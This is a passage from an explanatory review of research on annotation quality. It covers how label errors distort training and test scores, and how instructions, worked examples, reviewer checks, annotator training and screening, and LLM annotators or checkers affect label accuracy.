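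Zhu and Kang tested the effect of real human errors by training five models on the original 600 BIRD examples and on their corrected version. Accuracy was 5–12% lower with the originals. This shows that developers cannot count on training to overcome whatever mistakes annotators make, but more than half of the original examples were faulty, so it does not show what an error rate of 5% or 10% would do. In the mathematics experiments, where half of the answers were wrong, algorithms designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not restore performance. Some of those algorithms assume that errors occur at random and at a known rate, but Zhu and Kang note that in practice errors depend on the question and are hard to predict.

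### Why errors in test data distort scores directly

Many correct labels can outweigh a wrong one during training, but a wrong label in a test changes the score directly, because each test label determines whether one answer counts as right. Diochnos therefore uses "risk" only for a model's error rate against correct labels, and calls the rate against possibly faulty labels "disagreement". Strictly speaking, most published scores measure agreement with the test labels.

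The formula for random errors applies here too. If 5% of the yes/no labels in a test are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. Two models with true accuracies of 99% and 97% would score 94.1% and 92.3%. They stay in the right order on average, but the difference between them is harder to distinguish from chance. A reader who sees a score of 94% cannot tell how many of the 6 lost points are due to the model's mistakes and how many to the annotators'.

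Shared errors can make a worse model outscore a better one. If the test set contains the mislabelled young robins, a model that recognises every robin scores 96%, while a model that has learned the annotators' mistake scores 100%. This is especially likely when the same annotators, working from the same protocol, label both the training data and the test data. The scores won't reveal the problem, so someone has to check the test labels against an independent source, such as an ornithologist. Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so a project may be able to afford several expert opinions per test item even if it can't for the training data.

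## Experiments on written instructions

Majority voting and review remove few of the errors that annotators share, so a labelling protocol is most useful if it prevents them. The most direct way to test whether it does is to give different annotators different versions of the protocol, have everyone label the same items, and compare the labels with known answers. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, found no earlier work on instructions for medical images and ran such an experiment with 864 annotators.

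### Three versions of the same instructions

The task was to outline every medical instrument in still frames from videos of keyhole bowel surgery. Rädsch and colleagues chose 234 frames from a dataset that already had high-quality reference outlines and wrote three sets of instructions as slides.

| Version | Slides | Words | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | A definition of an instrument, examples, and rules for common situations |
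| Extended text | 10 | 446 | The same, plus counterexamples, exceptions and rules for uncommon situations |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | The same rules, illustrated with marked-up frames and captions |

All three versions define an instrument as a long, rigid object placed inside the patient and operated from outside. Under the minimal text, any hole in an instrument counts as part of it. The extended text defines a hole more exactly and makes an exception for the trocar, a tube through which surgeons pass other instruments. Without this exception, much of the frame would be labelled as instrument when the camera is inside a trocar. The picture version illustrates such cases with coloured outlines and puts a red cross on objects that are not instruments.

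The annotators came from four annotation companies and from MTurk. Each of the five suppliers labelled all 234 frames four times under each of the three versions of the instructions, producing 14,040 annotated images. The 156 company annotators labelled 72 images each, and the 708 MTurk workers labelled about four each. Each annotator worked with only one version, and the researchers did not answer questions about the instructions.

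To compare an annotator's outline with the reference, Rädsch and colleagues used the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of pixels inside the annotator's outline, B is the set inside the reference outline, and A ∩ B is the set inside both. If each outline covers 1,000 pixels and they share 900, the score is 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.9. Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0, which Rädsch and colleagues called a severe error. An annotator can make this error by overlooking an instrument completely.

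### Longer text made no difference, but pictures did

The extended text had no significant effect compared with the minimal text. The number of severe errors rose by 0.4% at the median supplier, with changes ranging from a 31.7% fall to a 14.8% rise. The median Dice score stayed the same, although the extended text included a reminder that "every pixel counts in surgery". In a survey by the same researchers, however, 298 company annotators generally expected comprehensive descriptions to improve their work.

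Instructions with pictures led to fewer severe errors than the extended text at all five suppliers. The reduction ranged from 13.6% to 52.3%, with a median of 33.9%. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between images and between annotators, the odds of a severe error with pictures were an estimated 0.37 times those with the minimal text, with a credible interval (a range of plausible values) of 0.28 to 0.50.

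An odds ratio of 0.37 means that the odds of an error fall by 63%, but the share of annotators who make the error falls by less. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). If 30% of annotators make a severe error on an image, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying by 0.37 gives 0.16, which corresponds to 14% of annotators. On a very hard image where 95% of annotators make a severe error, the same odds ratio lowers the share only to 88%. This helps explain why the total number of errors fell by about a third and not by two-thirds.

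The pictures seem to have helped annotators notice and recognise instruments, but they did not significantly improve the outlines of instruments that annotators had already found.

Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments, where annotators are probably more likely to make the same mistake. However, Rädsch and colleagues do not report how often annotators of the same image made the same severe error, so it is unclear how many of the errors that the pictures prevented would have remained after a majority vote.

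### Whether the pictures caused the improvement

The picture version also had more than twice as many words as the extended text. Some of these words are repeated, since the definition of an instrument appears on three slides and the list of counterexamples on two. Many others are in captions that apply a rule to a particular frame, for example by explaining that the object under the red cross is a bandage and so doesn't count. At least one caption adds information by ruling out a clamp, which isn't in the written list of counterexamples.

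The experiment therefore tested worked examples with captions, so it can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the captions. Extra length alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the 278 words that Rädsch and colleagues added to the minimal text brought no improvement. But they did not test a version that described the same worked examples in words alone.

The order of the versions is another possible explanation. Every supplier used the minimal text first, then the extended text, then the pictures, with at least ten days between rounds. Rädsch and colleagues chose this order so that details from a fuller version could not reach people working with a shorter one. But by the third round, each company had already handled the same frames twice. The annotators were new each time, but colleagues from earlier rounds could have given them tips.

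The second round did not go better than the first, as it should have if such tips had mattered much. But severe errors fell least on MTurk, where annotators have fewer chances to learn from colleagues. Crowdworkers may also have been unwilling to study 16 slides before labelling four images. Assigning annotators to the three versions at random, all in the same period, would have settled the question.

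The experiment used many images, but only 13 annotators at each company worked with each version of the instructions, so a few unusually careful annotators could have changed that company's result. All five companies improved, which makes it less likely that a few such annotators explain the overall result.

It is harder to know how far the result applies to other work. The study covers only one task, because the researchers feared that companies would recognise the design if it were repeated with other data. They also picked about half of the frames by hand, mostly to include difficulties such as motion blur, so the benefit could be smaller in a typical sample. The task is also visual, and someone who has never seen a trocar may not recognise one from a description, whereas a written example may be enough for someone labelling sentences.

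The choice of annotators mattered more than the choice of instructions. For company annotators, the odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those for crowdworkers (credible interval 0.06 to 0.12). This comparison is less well controlled, because the crowdworkers used different software and had far fewer images to practise on. The study also involved a commercial interest, because understand.ai, a company that provided the annotations, paid for part of it and had employed Rädsch. The study did not examine the effect of review before delivery, which Rädsch and other researchers tested later.

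### Text that settles the answer

Better written instructions can reduce errors even without pictures. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) describes an experiment that compared clear rules with incomplete rules and with standards, which are vaguer and leave more to the annotator's judgement.

| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
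| Standards | 74.9% |

Annotators with clear rules made about 40% fewer errors than those with standards. In the same experiment, a monetary incentive had a much smaller effect. Annotators who were offered one were 80.1% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the others.

Incomplete rules were only about 2 percentage points better than standards, so leaving gaps in a set of rules can remove most of their benefit. The longer surgical instructions may have failed to help because the minimal text already defined an instrument, and much of the added text covered uncommon situations that many frames did not contain. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

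Many projects have only weaker evidence that their instructions work. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares how well experts, students, crowdworkers and LLMs label the opinions a text expresses about particular aspects of something. The researchers assumed that clear instructions and a well-designed interface had reduced errors, but acknowledged they had not tested this. They also found shared errors, in which annotators had systematically misread parts of the guidelines.

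In *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023), annotators labelled financial concepts in a report of 1,291 sentences, and the researchers used their feedback to revise the guidelines. The annotators agreed more often on a second report, which the researchers took as a sign that the changes had worked. But the annotators had practised on the first report, and the second was shorter, at 562 sentences, and may have been easier. Higher agreement also does not show that the labels were more accurate.

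### When people copy the examples

Examples can also do harm. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well AI models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading instructions that contained sample questions. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common repeated phrase of two or more words in the samples, treating similar phrases as one. They then used text matching to count how many of the crowdworkers' questions contained it.

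On average, 73% of the sample questions and about 61% of the questions crowdworkers wrote followed the most common pattern. In QUOREF, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a passage refers to, 36% of the sample questions were variants of "What is the name", compared with 57% of the crowdworkers' questions in the training data and 60% in the test data.

People can use similar phrasing without copying, because some tasks lead them to the same phrases. Questions about the length of events, for example, often begin with "how long". Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without sample questions.

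| Task | Pattern | Without samples | With samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of events | "How long" | 38% | 68% |
| QUOREF | "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |

Ten students are too few for a precise estimate, but the effect was large in both tasks.

The copied patterns also affected model scores. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the datasets and compared their scores on test questions with and without the pattern. They used F1, which has the same formula as the Dice score but here measures how well a model's answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 100. Smaller models trained only on questions with the pattern averaged 55.9 on test questions with it and 42.2 on those without it. Larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0.

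The gaps were smaller when the models trained on all the questions (56.4 against 52.4 for the smaller models, and 54.8 against 53.4 for the larger ones). A test in which most questions follow the pattern therefore makes models look slightly better at the task than they are. The models in the study were very small by current standards, and the larger ones were less affected, so the distortion may be smaller for today's models.

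Unlike these crowdworkers, who were writing questions, an annotator choosing "robin" or "other" from a menu has no phrasing to copy. Narrow examples could still mislead annotators about what a category includes. If every picture in the bird protocol showed an adult robin, annotators might conclude that all robins have red breasts. The surgical slides reduced this risk by including rare cases and counterexamples.

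Adding more examples does not necessarily help. In five of the 14 datasets, which had relatively many examples, the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples and suggest showing each person a different random selection. Different selections make sense for writing tasks, but in labelling they could lead annotators to draw the line between two categories in different places.

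Labelling projects need examples of the cases that their written instructions leave unclear, and *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) proposes a way to find them. Crowdworkers first look for items whose correct label is unclear from the instructions. The person who commissioned the work then labels some of these items, and the system adds them to the instructions as examples. Other crowdworkers label a sample of the data with the new instructions, and the process repeats if the quality of the labels is still too low.

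### Giving the protocol to a language model

The effect of written instructions is hard to isolate with human annotators, because they also attend training sessions, ask colleagues for advice and develop unwritten habits. An LLM relies only on its prompt and its earlier training, so researchers can change one sentence of the instructions, keep everything else the same, and have the LLM label the same items again.

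Unwritten conventions can greatly affect how well coders agree. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, cite the case of a codebook for classifying statements about the outcomes of European Union summits, for example by whether the speaker claims the credit. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Other coders with only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

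Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, found a similar gap when people classified the intention behind messages in customer-service conversations. Three research assistants who had helped develop the guidelines had an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.23 for three who had only read them. The assistants who had helped were also more consistent in the other five tasks. They had practised on the data and discussed their disagreements, so information missing from the written guidelines is only one possible reason for the gap.

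*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested whether guidelines written for human annotators also help LLMs. The models marked terms, such as disease and chemical names, in 100 medical abstracts from each of three datasets. A mark counted as correct only if it covered exactly the right words and had the right category. The bare prompt contained a short description of the task and the list of categories. The table shows how F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when the models also received the full guidelines.

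| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

Guidelines helped every model on every dataset, but by very different amounts. The largest gains were on NCBI Disease, which divides diseases into unusual categories such as "DiseaseClass" and "Modifier". These names don't make clear where one category ends and the next begins. BC5CDR has only two categories, "Chemical" and "Disease", and the models did fairly well on it without guidelines. This suggests that guidelines help most when a project's categories differ from ordinary usage.

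The benefit also depended on the model. With the same guidelines for NCBI Disease, DeepSeek scored 0.55 in the version that reasons before answering and 0.29 in the version that does not.

Kim and colleagues then had the models revise the guidelines after comparing their own answers with the correct ones on ten abstracts. The revisions typically raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03, and Gemini was the only model with a statistically significant gain on all three datasets. In one case, a new rule cut the number of missed disease classes from seven to one, but revisions also caused models to mark some phrases they should have left alone.

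### First drafts and refined guidelines

Cheng and colleagues reported much larger gains from revision, using guidelines that people had refined. Three research assistants labelled a sample independently, discussed their disagreements and labelled it again until they agreed well enough. They repeated this with new samples until they reached the required agreement at the first attempt. Each then drafted guidelines, and they merged the drafts.

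GPT-4o labelled the data for six tasks, once with the refined guidelines and once with simpler ones adapted from existing research. Its agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with the refined guidelines. The gains were largest for two tasks on customer-service conversations, where kappa was below 0.1 with the simpler guidelines.

However, the human labels came from the same research assistants, who applied the refined guidelines, so when the model used the simpler guidelines, the researchers were marking it against rules it had never seen. Suppose a first draft of the bird protocol defines robins by their red breasts, and the final version also includes young robins. A model that follows the first draft perfectly will get every young robin wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose this design because they treated the refined guidelines as the definition of what they wanted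 to measure. The experiment shows that the refined guidelines brought the model closer to the team's definition, but not that the definition was better.

### Repairing individual rules

Tai and Li made much smaller changes to two published codebooks and tested them on new data. The first codebook is for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types of event. The researchers had an LLM, Llama 3.3, label 573 reports and compared the results with existing human labels. For each major type of disagreement, they read five to ten reports and decided whether the model, the human label or the codebook was at fault. They changed the codebook only if most of those reports showed the same problem in its wording.

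The model did worst on the category "Other", which the codebook defined mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. It labelled 30% of these events as assassinations. The codebook's definition of an assassination required deliberate targeting, but under a further note the label applied whenever someone found a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Tai and Li added conditions describing what belonged in "Other", and limited the note to reports indicating that the killers had singled out the victim. They then tested the revised codebook on 1,045 other reports.

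| Category | F1, original codebook | F1, revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The improvement in "Assassination" was not statistically significant. "Riot" improved although its entry had not changed, probably because the model labelled fewer riots "Other". The average hardly changed, because some other categories got worse. For instance, the model found 33% of government attacks on civilians with the original codebook and 26% with the revised one. Tai and Li had not revised that entry, because the human labels for nearly identical reports contradicted each other.

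LLMs sometimes ignore definitions and rely on what a category's name suggests. To check for this, Tai and Li replaced the names with codes such as "L001". The revision still improved the results for "Other", so the model was using the new text.

The other codebook, on European Union summits, contained a contradiction. One passage classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while another allowed a speaker to claim or share credit for future actions. Tai and Li resolved this by classing such statements as descriptive only if they credit nobody in particular. On new data, F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for statements that share credit, and from 0.651 to 0.679 on average across the four categories.

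### Why people may respond differently

These experiments show that changing only the text of a protocol can change the labels, and that a gap or contradiction in it can cause the same mistake repeatedly. They do not show how much improving the text would help human annotators.

Even two LLMs can respond differently to the same revision. When Tai and Li gave the revised codebooks to another model, Gemma 4, the changes for political violence also improved its results, but the change for European summits did not produce the same gains. Their further revision, based on Gemma's mistakes, raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029 and Llama's average over all four categories by 0.035. Since a clarification written for one model can worsen another's results, there is little reason to assume that it will help a person.

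People may also skim a protocol once and forget the exceptions, while an LLM can receive the whole text with every item. Cheng and colleagues argue that people need concise guidelines that don't overload their attention, whereas LLMs do best with exhaustive ones. They did not test this on people, but it fits the surgical experiment, in which human annotators gained nothing from longer text. People can also make sensible guesses when the text has a gap, so filling the gap may help them less than it helps a model.

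Some evidence suggests that incomplete guidelines lead people and LLMs to make the same mistakes. In Cheng and colleagues' task on customer-service messages, most of the LLMs agreed more with people who had only read the guidelines than with those who had helped develop them. The researchers suggest that the LLMs and the readers made the same mistakes because both lacked the unwritten rules. If so, a project could run an LLM on its draft protocol as a cheap first pilot and examine the disagreements before paying any annotators.

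Tai and Li suggest a more direct test, in which independent human coders apply both the original and the revised codebook, but they did not run it. Their F1 scores measure how well a model reproduces the existing human labels, so a revision could raise the score by leading the model to repeat the coders' mistakes.

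## Experiments on training, feedback and review

*Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compares spending money on better instructions with paying people to check the finished labels. The researchers used the same surgical images and three sets of instructions as in their earlier experiment, but this time they also had the labels from before and after review.

### What reviewers changed

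In the four annotation companies, annotators worked in small teams under an experienced reviewer, who often trained them as well. The reviewer looked at every labelled image, changed the outlines where that seemed necessary and sent the result to the customer. Customers normally see only this corrected version, but a software company that handles many annotation projects also saved the labels from before review, so Rädsch and colleagues could measure what the reviewers contributed.

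The full study covers 57,648 labelled images, 924 annotators and 34 reviewers. The main comparison covers 11,232 labelled images from the companies, before and after review.

Review made almost no difference to annotation quality for the typical image. With either longer version of the instructions, the median Dice score stayed the same at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. With the minimal text, review brought no substantial improvement at any company.

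But the typical image needed little correction. On a second measure, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the edges of two outlines match, every company's median was 0.98 or higher before review. Severe errors, such as a missed instrument, are more informative because they show how review affected the worst images. The table gives the share of images with at least one severe error before and after review.

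| Company | Minimal text | Extended text | Extended text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

With the extended text, reviewers at Companies 2 and 3 removed about a third of these errors, while those at Companies 1 and 4 removed almost none. With the minimal text, review at Company 2 made the labels worse. Rädsch and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the short text left reviewers to decide what counted as an instrument, and a reviewer who decided wrongly repeated the mistake across the whole team's images. The extended text lists objects that do not count, which may be why Company 2's review helped when that text was used.

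The number of changes reviewers made was a poor indicator of how useful those changes were. Reviewers at Company 1 altered about one image in three, but the rate of severe errors barely changed. Reviewers at Company 4 altered about one in ten, and that company delivered better labels with the two longer versions.

### Review compared with better instructions

Averaged over the four companies, annotators given the minimal text made severe errors on about 20% of images, and adding review left the figure at about 20%. Giving annotators the version with pictures reduced it to about 12% without review and to between 10% and 11% with review. Rädsch and colleagues conclude that customers should improve their instructions before considering review. They also argue that better instructions take relatively few resources, although they do not give the cost of better instructions or of review.

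At Companies 2 and 3, review was about as effective as adding pictures to the text, though the averages show a larger difference. Severe errors remained on 13% and 17% of their images, respectively, with the extended text and review, and on 14% and 16% with pictures and no review.

However, a customer would have trouble finding such companies, because the quality of review was not systematically related to a company's price, size or region. Better instructions were the safer investment, because instructions with pictures worked better than minimal text at all four companies.

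### Hard images

To find out where review is most useful, the companies labelled all 4,050 frames in the dataset twice, using the instructions with pictures. The researchers also recorded what made each frame difficult, such as motion blur or poor lighting, and estimated how each difficulty affected the odds that review would improve the labels.

Labelling errors were more likely when instruments were underexposed, overlapping or partly hidden. Most difficulties specific to surgery, such as blood or reflections on an instrument, made no significant difference, but smoke did. Rädsch and colleagues suggest training a model to pick out hard images so that reviewers can concentrate on them.

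The suggestion is sensible but untested. The analysis counted any improvement, however small, and grouped images that reviewers had made worse with those they had left unchanged. Reviewers may simply change hard images more often, improving some and making others worse.

### Why company review corrected so little

The reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators. Rädsch and colleagues refused to answer questions about the content of the instructions, so that no company would have an advantage. In an ordinary project, a reviewer who doubts whether a bandage counts as an instrument can ask the customer and pass the answer on to the team. Reviewers in the experiment could not do this, so the results probably understate how much review can help when the customer answers questions.

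The study also measured only the corrections that reviewers made. The annotators knew that someone would check their work, which may have made them more careful or tempted them to leave difficult outlines to the reviewer. Comparing labels before and after review therefore cannot show what would happen if a company stopped reviewing.

The evidence comes from one task and is not independent of the earlier experiment on instructions. Both studies used the same 234 frames and 708 crowdworkers, and the numbers of labelled images match, so the original labels appear to be the same. The two papers therefore count as one result on the value of pictures.

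Review looks better in a small trial where the reviewers had already proved more accurate than the people they checked. In *CoRefi*, Bornstein, Cattan and Dagan (2020) asked five crowdworkers to mark which phrases in a set of news articles referred to the same person, place or event. The two most accurate then reviewed new work by two of the others. All four reviews brought the labels closer to existing expert ones. One annotator's score rose from 76.2 to 84.4 with one reviewer and to 79.7 with the other.

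This is weak evidence, because there were only two reviewers and two sets of articles, and Bornstein and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers would have done equally well starting from scratch. Still, it suggests that for review to be useful, the reviewer must know something the annotator doesn't. The company reviewers in the surgical study were experienced, but the study did not establish that they could outline instruments more accurately than their teams.

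### A tutorial that annotators must pass

Training can prevent errors that annotators make when they skim or misunderstand a written protocol. *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) tested a procedure called gated instruction, in which crowdworkers must show that they understand the rules before they start work.

The task was to read a sentence that mentions a person and a place, and mark whether it states that the person was born, lived or died there, or has that nationality. The official guidelines accept only what the sentence states directly. If a sentence mentions only that someone works in a city, marking that they live there is an error, even though they probably do. The guidelines have exceptions. *Cicero* (2018), a study of crowdworkers who debate their answers, notes one of them: labellers may assume that people who hold national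 office live in the country they serve, but may not make the same assumption about city officials and their cities.

Gated instruction has three phases:

- In the tutorial, workers read a definition of each relation and label practice sentences. The software explains every mistake at once, and workers cannot continue until they have corrected it.
- They then answer five gold items, again with feedback. Anyone who gets most of them wrong has to leave.
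- In the real work, which comes in batches of 20, hidden gold items appear in the second, fourth and eighth batches. Workers must keep an accuracy of at least 80% on the last ten.

For their hidden tests, Liu and colleagues chose gold items that people tend to get wrong if they have not understood the rules. They could make these tests less frequent as the work went on because, in their experience, workers who started out accurate stayed accurate.

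Workers received 10,000 sentences that crowdworkers had already labelled for another research team. That team had used gold items too, and had taken the majority of five labels per sentence. Two of the study's authors then checked 200 randomly chosen examples by hand against the official guidelines.

| | Earlier team | Gated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of marked relations that were right) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
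| Recall (share of true relations that workers marked) | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Half of the relations in the earlier labels were wrong, even after a vote among five people. The five probably shared many of these errors, since most readers would infer that someone who works in a city lives there. Liu and colleagues do not break the errors down by type, so this is a guess.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Different people labelled the sentences at different times, and the tutorial, the entrance test and the schedule of gold items all changed together. The tutorial taught the same guidelines that the authors used for marking, and the authors do not describe what the earlier workers had learned. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in the definition of a correct label. The authors also marked a sample of labels that included their own, and disagreed on 13% of it before settling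 on final answers.

The better labels improved a model. It scored an F1 of 0.40 when trained only on 700,000 examples that software had labelled. Adding the 10,000 sentences with the earlier team's labels raised this to 0.43, and adding the same sentences with the new labels instead raised it to 0.47.

Good annotator training also made repeat labelling less worthwhile. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues collected ten labels for each of 2,000 sentences and compared ways of spending a fixed budget. A simple model learned more from single labels on many sentences than from majority votes of three or more on fewer sentences. This result applies to training data, and a second label may still be worth paying for in a test set.

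### Choosing annotators

Gated instruction both trains people and removes those who fail, so it is unclear which helped more. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) varied training and screening separately in an experiment on MTurk, according to Adam's *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, a summary written for a class at Virginia Tech. Three of the tasks were to estimate how many people were in a photograph, rate the mood of tweets, and find the word that did not belong in a list of five.

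Some workers first had to pass a reading test. Others were trained by seeing examples and had to label a few items correctly. Some could also earn double pay if their answer matched the majority's.

On the first two tasks, nearly all combinations of these measures produced significantly better labels than no intervention, and using all three together worked best. The bonus had the least effect, and workers given only the bonus did slightly worse on all three tasks. This fits the experiment on rules and standards, where money mattered much less than clear instructions. A bonus for matching the majority also rewards workers for predicting a shared error as much as for getting the answer right.

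On a fourth task, rating the credibility of tweets, preparation gave better labels than a process in which workers successively improve one another's answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adam points out that preparation costs less even if the two are equally good, because a project trains each worker once but has to repeat the improvement process for every item.

Past approval ratings seem to be a poor substitute for a test. In the same experiment, workers who met a common requirement on MTurk, a 95% approval rate and 100 completed tasks, did worse than workers admitted without it. Rädsch and colleagues required a 98% approval rate and more than 5,000 completed tasks, but about 20% of the images from MTurk were still spam, where the worker had drawn something worthless to collect the fee. The companies produced no spam and charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what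 the same work cost on MTurk.

### Training combined with a second annotator

In *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2020), Roit, Klein and colleagues trained crowdworkers for a harder task. Workers are given a sentence and one of its verbs. They write every question about the verb that the sentence answers, such as who did it and why, and mark the answers, and their usual mistake is to leave something out.

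The researchers opened a trial round to everyone and invited the better workers to continue. These 30 people read short guidelines and completed two practice rounds of 15 verbs each, and after each round they received an email explaining their errors and omissions. Eleven joined the final team. For the real work, two of them labelled each verb independently, and a third merged and corrected the results.

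In the earlier dataset used for comparison, an untrained worker wrote the questions and other workers checked them. Three of the authors compiled a reference set for 100 verbs without knowing which dataset each answer came from.

| | Earlier dataset | Trained team |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Recall | 70.5% | 95.5% |
| Payment per verb | about 51¢ | 54.2¢ |

In the earlier checks, up to five people judged whether each question was valid, but they could not add a question that the first worker had missed. The checks could therefore improve precision, which was already close to the trained team's, but not recall.

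Training may have contributed less to the improvement than these figures suggest. If each of two workers independently found 70.5% of the answers, together they would find

1 − (1 − 0.705)² ≈ 91%

Much of the rise to 95.5% could thus have come from the second worker alone. But two people tend to overlook the same obscure answers, so the second worker probably contributed less than that. Roit and colleagues did not test trained workers singly or untrained workers in pairs, which would have shown how much the second worker contributed. They had also clarified the guidelines on when to split one answer into several.

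The payments do not seem to include training, which took each participant about two hours and a trainer about half an hour per participant. For 30 people, that is 60 hours of paid practice and 15 hours of the trainer's time. This adds little to the cost per verb when there are thousands of verbs to label, but if a project needs only a few hundred labels, it might be better for the researchers to do the labelling themselves.

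Software can do part of the teaching. In the news-article trial, an automated tutorial took workers 11 minutes on average and explained each mistake with a prepared message. Bornstein and colleagues still spent 30 to 40 minutes per person giving individual feedback to workers who had already passed the earlier selection and training.

### Help while people are labelling

Annotators may forget their training or meet items unlike any it covered. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) addressed this by showing crowdworkers expert-labelled examples similar to the text they were annotating. A comparison group had only the usual instructions with a few fixed examples. The workers with matched examples agreed with experts much more, as measured by kappa, and found the examples useful in 72% of cases on average. The method needs expert-labelled examples before the main work begins, but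 a project that has written gold items already has a small set.

A program can also help annotators by checking each label against the protocol. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) tried this with Czech sentences in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*. Their annotators link each word to the word it depends on and label the link, so that in "The cake will be auctioned", "cake" is the subject of the verb. Under one rule drawn from the guidelines, the program reports an error if a word that depends on a noun has the label for an adverbial. Annotators could run the checks after each sentence and correct any errors they found.

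Four annotators worked with and without these rules. In some rounds, they could also look at an earlier annotation of the sentence's meaning, made by other people. They labelled half of the material from scratch and half by correcting a program's draft. The table shows how often they gave a word both the right link and the right label.

| Help available | Correcting a draft | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
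| None | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Checking rules | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| Second annotation | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Both | 96.6% | 96.8% |

The rules alone brought no significant improvement, but the second annotation did. When annotators working from scratch had both, their error rate fell from 5.5% to 3.2%. A checking rule can only catch a label that the guidelines forbid in that position, so it misses wrong labels that the guidelines allow there. The second annotation gives information about the sentence itself, which may be why it helped more.

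Mikulová and colleagues had expected the rules to do better, and suggest that the nine sets available were too few. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, since each condition used different texts and covered only 2,500 words. To produce the correct answers, the people who set the guidelines settled the cases where the four annotators' versions differed, so a mistake that all four made would have counted as correct.

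When annotators had no other help, kappa was 0.96 for labels made from scratch and 0.99 for corrected drafts, but accuracy was about the same. The researchers attribute the extra agreement to the drafts' influence on the annotators' judgement. Judged by kappa alone, the drafts would have seemed to improve the labels. They did save time, since working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

### Turning the protocol into automatic checks

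Hand-written checks work for grammar because the rules are formal. A language model can check whether text follows instructions in ordinary language, such as "keep a professional tone". *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Uber AI Solutions, Uber's data-labelling business. The system checks annotators' text as they write conversations for training AI models.

An LLM first breaks the protocol into separate rules, then splits any that contain more than one requirement and merges those that overlap. The system then sorts the rules by how hard they are to check. Ordinary code checks formatting, such as a limit of 20 to 150 words per message. A small, fast model checks simple matters, such as whether the first message includes a greeting. Rules that call for judgement go to a larger model, which writes a short rationale before deciding. All the checks run at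 the same time and typically take 2.3 seconds.

Malreddy and colleagues tested the system on artificial conversations, each with one deliberate violation of a 20-rule protocol.

| Type of rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Subjective | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Precision is the share of warnings that were justified. On subjective rules, six warnings in ten were false alarms. Some of these may reflect a defensible reading of a vague rule, since people also disagree about what sounds professional. Because of the false alarms, the system only makes suggestions, which annotators can ignore.

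Splitting the protocol into separate rules may be part of the problem. Whether a remark is unprofessional can depend on what the rest of the protocol asks for, and a checker given one rule at a time lacks this context. When the larger model received all the rules in one prompt, it did somewhat better on the subjective ones, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.55, but it took nearly 37 seconds and made more mistakes on formatting.

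In a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors that the system flagged. They dismissed the other 18%, which Malreddy and colleagues count as false positives. In the artificial test, only 62% to 67% of warnings were justified. The rate may have been higher in real use because real drafts contain more errors, or a larger share of formatting errors, than the artificial ones. Annotators may also have sometimes accepted a mistaken warning because rewording a sentence was easier than deciding whether the warning was right.

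The 82% figure is the share of warnings that people acted on. It does not measure how many errors the system missed or how many remained in the finished data. No comparison group worked without the system. Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that annotators were also gaining experience during the month, that the software's interface was improving and that projects may have varied in difficulty.

Even a perfect checker of this sort would enforce the protocol's mistakes too, such as the red-breast rule for young robins.

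## Projects that tracked errors or agreement over time

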